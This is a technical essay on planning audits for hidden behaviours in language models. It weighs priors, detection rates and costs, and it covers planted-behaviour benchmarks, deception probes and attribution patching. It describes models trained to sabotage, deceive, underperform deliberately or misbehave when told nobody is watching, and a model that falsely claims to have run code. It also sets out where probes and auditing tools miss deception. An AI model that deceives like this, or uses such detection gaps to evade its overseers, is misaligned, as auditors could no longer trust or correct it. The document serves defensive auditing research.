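| False positives per neutral turn | False claims detected | Any deception detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

One failed look leaves deception with 43% of its original weight at a 2% false-positive rate, and 81% at a 1% rate. An auditor who used 0.979 as $q$ would wrongly think that the failure almost ruled out deception.

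These figures come from only 37 runs with false claims. The 56.8% figure is 21 of those 37, with a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 73%. Even a perfect result in 37 runs is compatible with a true rate as low as about 91%.

Zhang and colleagues also counted false positives per turn but detections per run, and runs averaged 16 turns across all the agents they tested. If false positives were independent between turns, a 2% rate per turn would flag about 28% of honest runs. The AUROC is too high for that, assuming it compares whole runs. The 43% of deceptive runs below the threshold would rank below every flagged honest run, which would reduce the AUROC by at least 0.43 × 0.28, or 0.12. The AUROC is only 0.021 below a perfect score, so the detector can flag at most about 5% of honest runs at this threshold. The false positives must therefore be concentrated in relatively few runs.

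The choice of threshold depends partly on the cost of checking alarms. Suppose a set of transcripts contains 1,000 neutral turns and one run with a false claim, and the auditor checks alarms from the highest score down. The 1%, 2% and 5% thresholds then give about 10, 20 and 50 false alarms. Checking the first 10 finds the run with probability 0.189, the next 10 add 0.379, and the last 30 add 0.432. The probability gained per false alarm is therefore 0.019, then 0.038, then 0.014. Because this ratio rises before it falls, the auditor should use the block index and treat the first 20 alarms as one look, with a ratio of 0.028. The rise could be due to chance, since there are only 37 positive examples.

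### How planted behaviours differ from real ones

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their planted behaviours may be easier to find than real ones, because narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of what a model represents. A behaviour that develops gradually during ordinary training might be represented more diffusely.

Detection probability also depends on the type of concealment. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a human auditor working with an auditing agent on two benign models and three that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it. The pair identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. This is encouraging for overt sabotage, but three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true detection probability as low as 29%. The result also gives little information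 about models that conceal what they are doing.

Planting a behaviour can leave unintended clues too. In AuditBench, 11.2% of the training pairs for the KTO models contained a user's message where the model's answer should have been, so some models learned to write made-up user messages after their answers. Sheshadri and colleagues found such messages in about 20% of the 11,060 audit transcripts they scanned, almost all from KTO models. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. An auditor who missed such an error might measure how well a tool detects the training mistake, or how much the mistake distracts the agent.

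The benchmark's builders also choose the mixture of test models. AuditBench gives document and transcript models equal weight, but nobody knows which kind more closely resembles real hidden behaviours. If an auditor thinks only one real case in ten is like a document model, the best tool's average $q$ falls from 58% to about 37%.

Some behaviours may be undetectable with a given tool. Anthropic's agent for building behavioural tests distinguished models with a planted behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs, but its failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours. Boyer records 50 runs on each of ten behaviours for a separate agent that searched for unspecified behaviours through conversation. This agent failed to identify hard-coded test answers and deliberate underperformance on research tasks. The auditor should therefore give some probability to $q$ being close to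 zero, even if the average over all test models is high.

### Priors from changes to the model

An auditor who suspects that a particular round of training introduced the behaviour can compare the model with the version from before that training. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes two ways. One takes the changes in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and keeps only the strongest direction of change. The other compares the two models' predictions for the next piece of text and amplifies the differences to reveal words that the trained model normally suppresses. On AuditBench, the weight-based method did substantially better than earlier methods on document models, but stayed near the baseline on transcript models. The prediction-based method performed about as well and doesn't always need the original model.

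These methods are mainly designed to reveal what the behaviour is. To get a prior for where it is, the auditor could measure how much each layer changed and give a higher prior to layers that changed more. If $d_i$ is the size of the change in layer $i$, one simple formula for $n$ layers is

$$p_i = (1-w)\,\frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j} + \frac{w}{n},$$

where $w$ is the weight on treating all the layers equally. For three layers with changes of 6, 3 and 1, the unadjusted priors are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. With $w$ = 0.5 they become about 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22.

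The adjustment is important because a layer that changed a lot need not contain the hidden behaviour. In the AuditBench models, the weights changed both when the model learned the behaviour and when it learned not to confess to it, and the training data also included ordinary conversations. A layer might have changed a lot only because the model learned not to confess. Comparing versions also reveals nothing about a behaviour that the earlier version already had. Another possible source of priors is attribution scores, which estimate how much each component contributes to an output.

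Models with planted behaviours could show how much to trust these priors, but the person who planted a behaviour usually doesn't know which layers contain its trace. If one look at a layer finds the behaviour in 30 of 100 such models, the estimate of $pq$ is 0.3. This doesn't separate $p$ from $q$, because the trace might be in that layer in 30 of the models and always be detected, or in 60 and be detected half the time.

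This makes no difference for the first look, because the index uses only the product of $p$ and $q$, but it matters after a failure. A second look in the same layer would find nothing new if detection were perfect, but would find the behaviour in another 15 of the 100 models on average if the detection probability were one half. The auditor can distinguish these cases by repeating the look on the planted models with fresh data and counting the new successes.

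### Priors from past cases

Past audits can also suggest priors, but they record only the behaviours that someone found. Suppose ten earlier audits found eight traces in one group of layers and two in another. If the tools had detection probabilities of 0.8 in the first group and 0.2 in the second, ten traces in each group would produce these counts on average. Using the raw counts would give the first group a prior of 0.8 instead of 0.5, and its detection probability would then enter the index twice. Dividing each count by the detection probability removes this bias, though the result is very uncertain when the count is small.

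If there are few past cases, the auditor can add one imaginary case to each group so that no prior is zero. The auditor should add more if the audited model has a different design from the earlier ones, since layer 20 in one model may have a different function from layer 20 in another.

The auditor needs a separate prior for whether the model has any hidden behaviour, and a benchmark in which every model has a planted behaviour provides no evidence about this. If the auditor starts at 10% and three runs with the best AuditBench tool fail, the probability falls to about 1.8%, treating the document and transcript models as two equally likely types. Applying the average detection rate to each run would instead give 0.8%. Both results depend heavily on the initial 10%, so an auditor should report how the conclusion changes with other starting values.

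### Computing costs

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that nine AI agents did 800 hours of research for about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including the cost of training models. According to Boyer's notes, each run of Anthropic's auditing agent took three to eight hours, which would cost $66 to $176 at that rate. This estimate is rough because audits may use different models, longer inputs or less training than that research did.

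On the same assumptions, ten runs would cost $660 to $1,760, plus the cost of the outer agent. The combined search finds the hidden goal 42% of the time, compared with 13% for a single run, and costs at least ten times as much. If a person could check each report cheaply and reliably, running the agent repeatedly and stopping at the first correct report would be better. With up to ten independent runs, this would succeed about 75% of the time, often before the tenth run. The outer agent is useful mainly when people are too expensive or too slow to check the reports.

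AuditBench limits the investigating agent's writing to about 25,000 tokens in every configuration, but the total amount of computation varies. One large request to a helper model produces 100 inputs, and the audited model answers each with up to 128 tokens, so the audited model alone can generate up to 12,800 tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues prepared about 318 conversations per model for Petri, each up to 15 turns long, before the agent started. An auditor should count this preparation as a set-up cost, because later runs can reuse the results.

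Measuring $q$ also takes a lot of compute. The 13 set-ups required 11,648 runs and about 290 million tokens from the investigating agent. Sheshadri and colleagues describe full agent runs as expensive and developed their tools using simpler tests of whether the output contained useful evidence.

The set-up cost of a sparse autoencoder depends on whether one already exists for the chosen layer. Sheshadri and colleagues used one that the company Goodfire had already released for Llama 3.3 70B. If none exists, the auditor must train one. The cost of training grows with the amount of training data and the size of the autoencoder, and a short trial run on the same hardware gives a reasonable first estimate.

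Training for several layers at once can save money, because the auditor can collect activations from all of them in a single pass through the model. The layers then share part of the set-up cost, like the rooms that share an entrance hall in the earlier example. If the auditor charges the full cost to every layer, the estimate for each one will be too high.

### The cost of people's time

A log of hours spent on earlier audits is the best source for staff costs. It should include time spent on false leads, because the cost of a look includes everything the auditor does before moving on. A log of only successful audits would probably lead to an underestimate of that cost.

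The cost of checking suspicions can change which tool an auditor should use first. The best AuditBench tool's success rate is 1.63 times that of chat alone, so it is the better first choice if a run costs less than 1.63 times as much. Suppose a chat-only run costs $20 in computing and a run with the tool costs $60. On these costs alone, the auditor should start with chat. But if each run produces ten suspicions and each takes $40 of an analyst's time to check, the total costs are $420 and $460. A run with the tool now costs about 10% more, so the auditor should use the tool first.

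## Ranking model components by a cheap score before testing them

An auditor who can make a model show a behaviour may still want to know which components produce it. Large models have too many components to test them all. Researchers therefore give each one a rough score that takes little computation, then test from the highest score down, which in the simplest case is the index rule.

### Testing one component at a time

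The standard test is *activation patching*, which uses two prompts that differ in a controlled way. For example, *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses one prompt with Barcelona as the city and Spain as the country, and another with Beijing and China. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations. They then rerun it on the Barcelona prompt, but replace one component's activation with its value from the Beijing prompt and recompute the later layers. If "Spain" becomes a much less likely answer, the component matters.

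Let $a$ be the component's activation on the first prompt, $a'$ its activation on the second, and $F$ a measure of the output, such as the log probability of the right answer. The effect of the component is the absolute value of

$$I = F(a') - F(a),$$

where everything else in the model starts from the first prompt. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that this direction tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Inserting $a$ into a run on the second prompt tests whether it is sufficient.

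Each test requires another forward pass, one run of the model from input to output. A neuron may matter at one token and not at another, so Kramár and colleagues count it separately at each token. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion of these neuron positions on a 1,024-token prompt. At a thousand forward passes per second, testing them all for a single pair of prompts would take about a month.

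### Scoring every component at once

*Attribution patching* estimates the same effects from the slope of $F$ at the starting point:

$$\hat I = (a' - a)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}.$$

For a single neuron, the estimated effect is the change in its activation times the slope. If the activation rises from 2 to 5 and the slope is 0.1, the estimated effect is 0.3. One backward pass, the calculation that developers use to train a network, gives the slopes for all components. Scoring every component therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are.

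Kramár and colleagues sort the components by the absolute value of this estimate and run activation patching in that order, a step they call *verification*. A score that is too high wastes one test, because verification reveals the true effect. Scoring a component far too low does more harm, because the researcher may stop before testing it.

For example, suppose a model has 1,000 components and only these five have large effects:

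| Component | True effect | Estimated effect | Place in the estimated ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.02 | 400 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.45 | 3 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.28 | 4 |

The researcher finds four of the five components in four tests but needs 400 to find C. With accurate scores, the researcher would find all five in five tests. The researcher doesn't know that a fifth component exists, so they might reasonably stop after a hundred tests with no further success.

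*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) studies how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". One attention head that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest true effect of 144 heads. Attribution patching underestimates this effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th, so finding the seven most important heads takes at least 27 tests if they are tested in ranked order.

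### How well the ranking works

Kramár and colleagues measure a ranking by the number of forward passes needed to verify the $K$ components with the largest true effects, including the cost of the scores. They divide this by the cost under a perfect ordering, which needs only $K$ tests. The relative cost is the geometric mean of these ratios over different values of $K$, with each $K$ weighted by $1/K$ so that neither small nor large values dominate. A perfect ordering has a relative cost of 1. In the invented example, the ratios for $K$ from 1 to 5 are 1, 1, 133, 100 and 80, ignoring the cost of the scores. The relative cost is about 5 instead of 1 entirely because of C.

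The experiments used four models from the open Pythia family, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. The inputs were three single prompt pairs, a set of 120 pairs about who receives an object, and a set of 100 pairs about choosing "a" or "an". Attribution patching took less computation than all the alternatives, including testing components in random order and patching them in groups. A corrected version, AtP\*, was better at finding components that the original scores missed, but its extra calculations are wasted when the original scores missed none.

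The scores were only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text fragments, so the method doesn't seem to need carefully matched prompts. Kramár and colleagues evaluated only the ranking, not how closely the estimates matched the true effect sizes.

### Why a score can be far too low

One cause is saturated attention. An attention head compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each position it can read, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. When one weight is close to 1, a small change to the query hardly affects the weights, so the slope is almost zero, but a completely different query could still move the attention to another position.

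Suppose an attention head divides its weight between two positions, and the first scores 6 units higher than the second, which gives it a weight of 0.998. With the query from the other prompt, the first scores 2 units lower than the second, and its weight falls to 0.119. The weight drops by 0.88, but extrapolating from the slope at the starting point gives a drop of only 0.02. AtP\* calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the slope only for the rest of the network. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two forward passes.

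The other cause is effects that nearly cancel, since a component can raise the output directly while lowering it through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the true total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives an estimated total of 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

To correct this, AtP\* recalculates the estimate once for each layer, each time blocking the slopes that pass through that layer. If $\hat I_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked, the new score in a model with $L$ layers is

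$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left|\hat I_\ell\right|.$$

The divisor is $L-1$ because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. Suppose there are 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one other layer. Blocking that layer gives 1.00, and blocking each of the ten unrelated layers gives 0.01, so the score is 1.10/11, or 0.10. The score matches the true effect exactly only by coincidence, but the component moves up the ranking as intended.

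This correction needs an extra backward pass for every layer. It helps less over many prompt pairs, because effects that cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP\* for single pairs. For sets of pairs, they recommend only the attention correction for attention components and ordinary attribution patching for neurons.

### Bounding what the ranking missed

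Even corrected scores can miss important components. Kramár and colleagues check for this by setting aside the top-ranked components and patching random subsets of the rest. Each subset includes each component with a small probability, such as 1% or 3%. They estimate a component's effect as the average effect of the subsets that contain it minus the average effect of those that don't.

In the invented example, suppose the researcher sets aside the top four components and patches 200 random subsets of the rest, including each component with 3% probability. About six subsets contain C, and their average effect differs from that of the other subsets by about 0.60. If the other components have small effects, this difference is clear long before the 400th individual test.

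A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the effect of any component outside the top group, at a chosen confidence level such as 99%. The calculation assumes the effects of components in a subset roughly add up. If they interact, the estimate for a component is off by its total interaction with the others multiplied by the inclusion probability, which is a reason to keep subsets small.

### How closely this follows the index rule

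Activation patching measures a component's effect exactly for the chosen prompts, so a test almost never misses a component with a large effect. Each test takes about one forward pass. With $q$ close to 1 and equal costs, the index rule reduces to testing each component once, in decreasing order of prior probability. If components with higher scores are more likely to matter, this is the same as sorting by score. The passes needed to compute the scores are shared by all components, so they don't affect the order.

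However, several components may contribute to a behaviour, so the search continues after the first success, and a failed test no longer raises the probability of every other component. If the researcher sets the order in advance, sorting by probability still gives the highest expected number of important components for any fixed number of tests. This is because the expected number found is the sum of the tested components' probabilities, even if the components are not independent.

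Testing components separately can also miss those that matter only in combination. If a later component compensates for the patched one, the measured effect may be small. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) reports patching the 50 highest-scoring heads one at a time, then running a joint search as a check. The joint search suppresses a growing group of heads, adding at each step the head whose suppression does the most further damage. It stops after ten heads, or when the latest one adds less than 5% of the damage that the first did.

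The score estimates how much the output would change, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean a 40% chance that the component matters. When all tests cost the same, only the order of the scores matters, but when costs differ, the index requires actual probabilities. Suppose one component has a score of 0.4 and costs 2 to test, while another has a score of 0.3 and costs 1. Dividing score by cost puts the second component first. But if past tests show that components with these scores matter 90% and 20% of the time, respectively, dividing probability by cost gives 0.45 and 0.20, and the researcher should start with the first component.

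For an auditor, the main limitation is that activation patching needs a prompt that triggers the behaviour. If neither prompt does, the auditor will not find the behaviour, whatever order they test the components in. The method is therefore better suited to explaining a behaviour the auditor has already seen than to discovering an unknown one.

### More accurate scores since 2024

Later benchmark results support using slope-based scores. *MIB* (2025) compares methods for finding the *circuit* behind a behaviour, the set of components that produces it. Attribution methods and methods that learn which components to switch off did better than most alternatives. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on this benchmark, reports particularly good results from combining methods and from filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

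*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes two newer ways to score components. EAP-IG averages the slope at several points between the two sets of activations, instead of taking it only at the starting point. In the saturated-attention example, averaging over five evenly spaced points predicts a drop of 0.89, close to the true 0.88. RelP replaces the slope with a different signal, which it computes in a single backward pass.

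Zhang and Wang found that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the way later parts of the network respond to the change. Their correction adds a term for how the slope itself changes:

$$\hat I + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $F$. This takes about three times as long as ordinary attribution patching. On Pythia-410M, it reduced the error from 4.4% to 1.0% for attention heads and from 35.2% to 11.7% for neurons.

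In the same comparison, AtP\* has errors of 2.9% and 33.8%, but these figures are weak evidence about the original method. Zhang and Wang wrote their own version because there was no official code. They list it as needing one backward pass, whereas the original needs one for every layer. They also measured the outputs of attention heads, while the original attention correction changes only the scores of queries and keys.

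More accurate estimates don't always give a much better ranking. On the GPT-2 task with repeated names, the correction hardly changed the overall agreement with the true ranking, although it moved the badly ranked head from 27th to 12th. On one Pythia task, the correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, but splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced it to 18%. On questions about facts, the error on Llama-3.1-8B was still 49% with five steps, compared with 53% for ordinary attribution patching.

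Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the correction term by the size of the original estimate to get a warning score. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate, but the researcher can limit extra computation to those flagged.

Simplifying the network has helped less. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing layer normalisation from GPT-2 left attribution patching about as inaccurate as before. Researchers had suspected this rescaling step of causing much of the error.

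### Learning from the tests already made

Testing one component can also improve the estimates for others, because it shows how far that component's score was from its true effect, and other scores may be wrong in the same way.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) describes a method called GUIDED-AP, which first tests a small random sample of components with both high and low scores. It adds the median error in this sample to every untested estimate, then spends the remaining tests on the highest scores. With 256 tests per layer on Gemma-2-9B, the method reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same computing time on verification alone.

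The sample has to include low-scoring components, because using the median error of only the highest-scoring ones made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings. GUIDED-AP mainly improved the estimated effects of components outside the top ten. It did little to help find the top ten, because both methods already found nearly all of them.

A second version learns from earlier prompts which components tend to have large errors, and tests those first. Across 10,000 prompts with 16 tests each, and compared with testing in score order at the same total cost, it reduced the average error on Qwen3-8B by 12% for sentences with repeated names but increased it by 20% for factual questions. Score order already worked well on the factual questions because the components with the largest scores had the largest errors. Where learning helped at this budget, it took an estimated 1,900 to 24,000 prompts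 for the gains to offset the cost of learning.

### Testing groups of components

A researcher can also search adaptively, testing many components at once and using the results to choose smaller groups. If only one component had any effect, the researcher could divide the components into three groups, patch each group, and repeat with the group that changed the output. This would find one neuron position among 2.7 billion in about 60 forward passes. Kramár and colleagues tested a version of this method, but attribution patching did better, probably because many components have some effect and patching a large group mixes those effects together.

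Another method tested, which resembles a bandit rule, alternates between trying every unverified component on one more prompt pair and fully verifying those with the highest average effects so far. It finds important components sooner than random testing if their effects appear on many pairs, but in the tests it was slower than attribution patching.

Later methods use groups in more elaborate ways. *K-MSHC* (2025) first removes heads from windows of neighbouring layers to find the layers that matter most, then narrows down the heads in those layers with binary search and random pruning. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) describes a method that gives each candidate a probability of inclusion, draws random sets that get smaller over time, and adjusts the probabilities according to each set's effect. The Gittins index doesn't solve this kind of bandit problem, because one test covers many arms.

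### When the scores fail

In some models the scores predict the true effects poorly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.089, which was not statistically significant, between attribution patching and activation patching in $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions. That result implies about 60 pairs of effects, so the true correlation could be as high as roughly 0.33, but a strong one is unlikely. If the scores had no relation to the true effects, the most important of 1,000 components would rank about 500th on average.

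Some researchers have gone back to testing components directly. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models make mistakes with brackets, used activation patching on attention heads because the circuits found with a faster approximation didn't account for enough of the model's performance.

Before relying on scores in an unfamiliar model, a researcher can test a random sample of components and compare their scores with their true effects. About 60 tests are enough to distinguish a strong correlation from none, but a sample this small could easily miss a single component whose score is badly wrong.

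## Choosing the next layer to inspect

Suppose an auditor has divided a model's layers into three groups and wants to know which to inspect first. One look means running a fresh batch of prompts through the model, applying a tool to one group of layers and checking the output. One of the groups, the late layers, has a set-up cost because nobody has trained a sparse autoencoder for it yet. The numbers in this example are invented.

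| Group | Prior $p$ | Detection probability $q$ | Cost of a look $c$ | Set-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle layers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Late layers | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4 | 10 |

For now, we assume that the trace is in exactly one group and that each new batch of prompts gives an independent chance of finding it.

The first look in the late layers costs 14 and finds the trace with probability 0.15, a ratio of 0.0107. A second look adds 0.075 to the probability at a cost of 4, which raises the ratio for the pair to 0.225/18, or 0.0125. A third look would lower the ratio, so the best block is two looks long. The block index, which is the highest ratio for any run of looks starting with the next one, is therefore 0.0125.

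The auditor may know the detection probabilities only roughly. The auditor can represent this uncertainty with a Beta(0.6, 1.4) distribution for the early layers and a uniform distribution for each of the others, which keeps the averages at 0.3 and 0.5. The Beta formula then gives the second version of each row below.

| Looks | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, $q$ known | 0.0600 | 0.0420 | 0.0294 | 0.0206 | 0.0144 | 0.0101 |
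| Early, $q$ uncertain | 0.0600 | 0.0280 | 0.0168 | 0.0114 | 0.0084 | 0.0065 |
| Middle, $q$ known | 0.0625 | 0.0313 | 0.0156 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 | 0.0020 |
| Middle, $q$ uncertain | 0.0625 | 0.0208 | 0.0104 | 0.0063 | 0.0042 | 0.0030 |

The first six looks are the same whether $q$ is known or uncertain: middle, early, early, middle, early, early. If $q$ is known, the auditor then looks once more in the middle layers and once more in the early layers before opening the late ones. These five early and three middle looks cost 17 in total. If $q$ is uncertain, the late layers have a block index of 0.0111, and the auditor opens them right after the first six looks, which cost 12 in total.

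Uncertainty lowers the value of the late layers by 11%, of the next middle look by a third, and of the fifth early look by 42%. The failures so far are evidence against the tool in the early and middle layers, but not in the late layers, where the auditor hasn't used it yet.

Inspecting the late layers at the wrong time does little harm here. After ten looks, both plans have made the same five early, three middle and two late looks. If $q$ is uncertain and the auditor follows the plan for known values, the expected cost of those ten looks rises only from 20.2 to 20.3. The uncertainty has a much larger effect on the conclusion after ten failures. The chance that all ten looks miss is 17% with known detection probabilities and 30% with uncertain ones, and the most likely location changes from the late layers to the middle ones.

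### Adding a cost for each move

Suppose that $q$ is known but every move between groups costs 1, perhaps because the auditor has to load another tool and remember how to read its output. The next table compares four orders for the same ten looks, where E, M and L stand for early, middle and late.

| Order | Expected cost of looks | Expected moves | Total if a move costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M E E M E E M E L L | 17.88 | 3.20 | 21.08 |
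| M E E E M M E E L L | 17.91 | 2.20 | 20.10 |
| M M E E E E E M L L | 18.04 | 1.48 | 19.52 |
| M M M E E E E E L L | 18.40 | 0.96 | 19.36 |

The first row gives the order without switching costs. All four orders end in the late layers after the same unsuccessful inspections, so the auditor can continue the same way after any of them. Finishing the middle layers before moving to the early ones is the best of the four when a move costs more than about 0.68.

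The switching cost can also delay inspection of the late layers. Under the earlier heuristic, which charges for a move in both directions, the late layers' best block has a ratio of 0.225/20, or 0.0113. This is still above the 0.0101 for a sixth early look, so the auditor moves to the late layers after five early looks. If the switching cost is more than about 2.2 per move, the sixth early look comes first.

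Collecting the activations from every layer in a single pass avoids part of this cost, although a person still has to switch between tools.

### Is the trace in only one layer?

The calculation so far depends on the trace being in exactly one group. Two sets of probe results from 2026 suggest this is often false, at least for deception the experimenter asked for.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested four Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once instructed to be honest and once instructed to give a false answer. Kumar trained a separate probe on every layer to tell the two kinds of answer apart. In all four models, every probe more than 30% of the way through the network had an AUROC above 0.996. Probes on earlier layers also scored highly, but Kumar warns that their scores may partly reflect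 the wording of the instruction.

The scores are so close that it is hard to tell which layer is best. In the 27B model, which has 62 layers, the 95% interval for the best layer runs from layer 9 to layer 61.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reports a similar plateau in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. Bajwa and Poesio told the model to be either honest or deceptive, then gave it 306 true statements, each cut off before the end. Probes at layers 11 to 20 all had an AUROC of at least 0.996. Probes for sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false belief, did best at layer 19, and probes for conversations with serious consequences did best at layer 20.

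They also added the probes' directions to the activations to see whether this changed how the model judged a conversation. The effect spread over neighbouring layers, so they intervened on blocks of five. For deception the best block was layers 11 to 15, close to the best layer for detection. For the other two properties it was layers 6 to 10, well before the layers where the probes worked best. Probes and interventions can therefore work best at different layers, so an auditor who uses both needs a separate prior for each.

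These experiments were easier than an audit for an unknown goal. The researchers knew what behaviour they were looking for, told the model to produce it and had labelled examples with and without it. Kumar's probes seem to have detected that the model had been told to deceive, and may not have detected deception itself. Between 29% and 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers contained the right answer, and in the two models where Kumar compared them, the probes scored these as highly as the successful lies. A goal not mentioned in the prompt might leave a weaker or more local trace.

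Layers with near-perfect scores on one dataset can still perform differently on another. When Kumar asked the 27B model to answer in styles such as slang or sarcasm, the probe at layer 27 fell to chance, with an average AUROC of 0.485. In a later experiment at layer 34, a probe trained on the same plain data averaged 0.921 on the four styles held out for testing. Kumar attributes the difference to the layer. However, the 4B model's score on those four styles also rose between the two experiments, from 0.78 to 0.92, with no reported change of layer, so something else may have contributed.

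### What overlap does to the rule

Overlap changes how the auditor should interpret a failure. For the same three groups, suppose the trace has a 0.2 probability of being readable only in the early layers, 0.1 only in the middle layers, 0.1 only in the late layers, and 0.6 in both the middle and late layers. The probabilities for the three groups are now 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7, which add up to 1.6.

Inspecting the middle layers fails to find the trace with probability 0.65. If it fails, the probability that the trace is readable in the late layers falls from 0.70 to 0.62, because the most likely kind of trace to be readable there would also be readable in the middle layers. The probability for the early layers rises from 0.20 to 0.31. In the standard problem, the failure would raise both probabilities.

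The auditor can't repair this by dividing the three probabilities by 1.6 so that they add up to one. The late layers would then start at 0.44 and rise to 0.56 after the failure, when they should fall. With known detection probabilities and the original costs, the auditor would then start inspecting the late layers after a total cost of 11. Calculating the overlap correctly delays this until seven early and four middle looks have failed, at a total cost of 23. By then, most of the traces that the late layers could reveal would already have shown up in the middle ones.

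The example assumes that misses in different layers are independent when both contain the trace. This is often false, because the same prompts may fail to trigger the behaviour anywhere in the model. Suppose a batch of prompts triggers it with probability 0.6, and the tool then finds a trace with probability 0.9, so that $q$ is 0.54. After a failure at one layer, the chance that this batch triggered the behaviour is only 0.13. Looking at another layer on the same batch then succeeds with probability 0.12, even if the behaviour is readable there. A new batch at the original layer succeeds with probability 0.54, so it is the better choice unless it costs more than 4.6 times as much as looking at the other layer.

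Repeating a probe on the same layer and data isn't a new look, and retraining it with a different random seed helps only if the first seed caused the failure. The auditor can use $r^m$ for $m$ failures only if each look adds something new, such as different prompts.

### Grouping the layers

The easiest fix is to group layers that reveal the same traces into one cell. On Kumar's data, all layers beyond 30% depth would form a single cell, and the auditor would test whichever of them has the lowest cost. The auditor can use models with planted behaviours to decide where the cell boundaries should be. If inspecting layer 20 succeeds on almost the same models as inspecting layer 24, the two layers belong in the same cell.

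Grouping layers is safe only if a look in one part of the group can reveal a trace in any other part. In the overlap example, the middle and late layers would have a combined prior of 0.8. But one-eighth of that probability is for a trace readable only in the late layers, which no number of looks at the middle layers can find. The auditor should include this blind spot in the distribution of $q$, as with any tool that may be unable to detect the target.

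### Searching hypotheses instead of layers

A cell can also be a hypothesis about what the hidden behaviour is, such as that the model flatters its users, hides errors in its code or protects a particular company. The auditor can make the probabilities add up to one by assuming that the model has at most one hidden behaviour, defining hypotheses that don't overlap, and adding one cell for "something else" and another for "no hidden behaviour". Each look then tests one hypothesis, at whatever layer suits the test.

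There is good evidence that the hypothesis matters more than the layer when training deception probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the layer, the training facts, the tokens and the pair of instructions that told the model to be honest or deceptive. The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the layer explained 2.7%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 5.8%. The Gemma comparison covered only layers 20, 25 and 31, so it doesn't test whether much earlier layers would do as well.

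Matching the instructions to the type of deception helped most when the general probe failed. On one set of lies told under pressure, the general probe had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing, while a probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697. Averaged over ten datasets, the best matching probe scored 0.797 and the general one 0.689. Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results, so 0.797 is an upper limit for an auditor who must choose in advance.

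Kumar found the same pattern with a different method. In the 27B model, a probe trained on factual lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs. In the two largest models, retraining probes at the layer that worked best for the other type of deception gave no improvement on average. An auditor whose probe finds nothing should therefore usually train one for a different type of deception before trying another layer.

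*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tests one hypothesis at a time. The auditor trains a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but allows only a small random fraction of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context learns to show it openly with less training than one that doesn't. The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour.

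They first built five test models that misbehaved only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting attacks couldn't distinguish these models from harmless controls, but training 5% of the weights could. They then trained each model on all five behaviours to see whether its own behaviour would stand out without a control model, and it did for four of the five. The exception was a model that left tasks unfinished, a behaviour that was hard to train into all five models. If this were an estimate of $q$, four successes in five would be compatible with values from about 28% to 99%.

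The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, which a large automated prompt search had already found. After training on 5% of the weights, the model showed this behaviour 64% as much as after training on all of them. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the prompt search had found.

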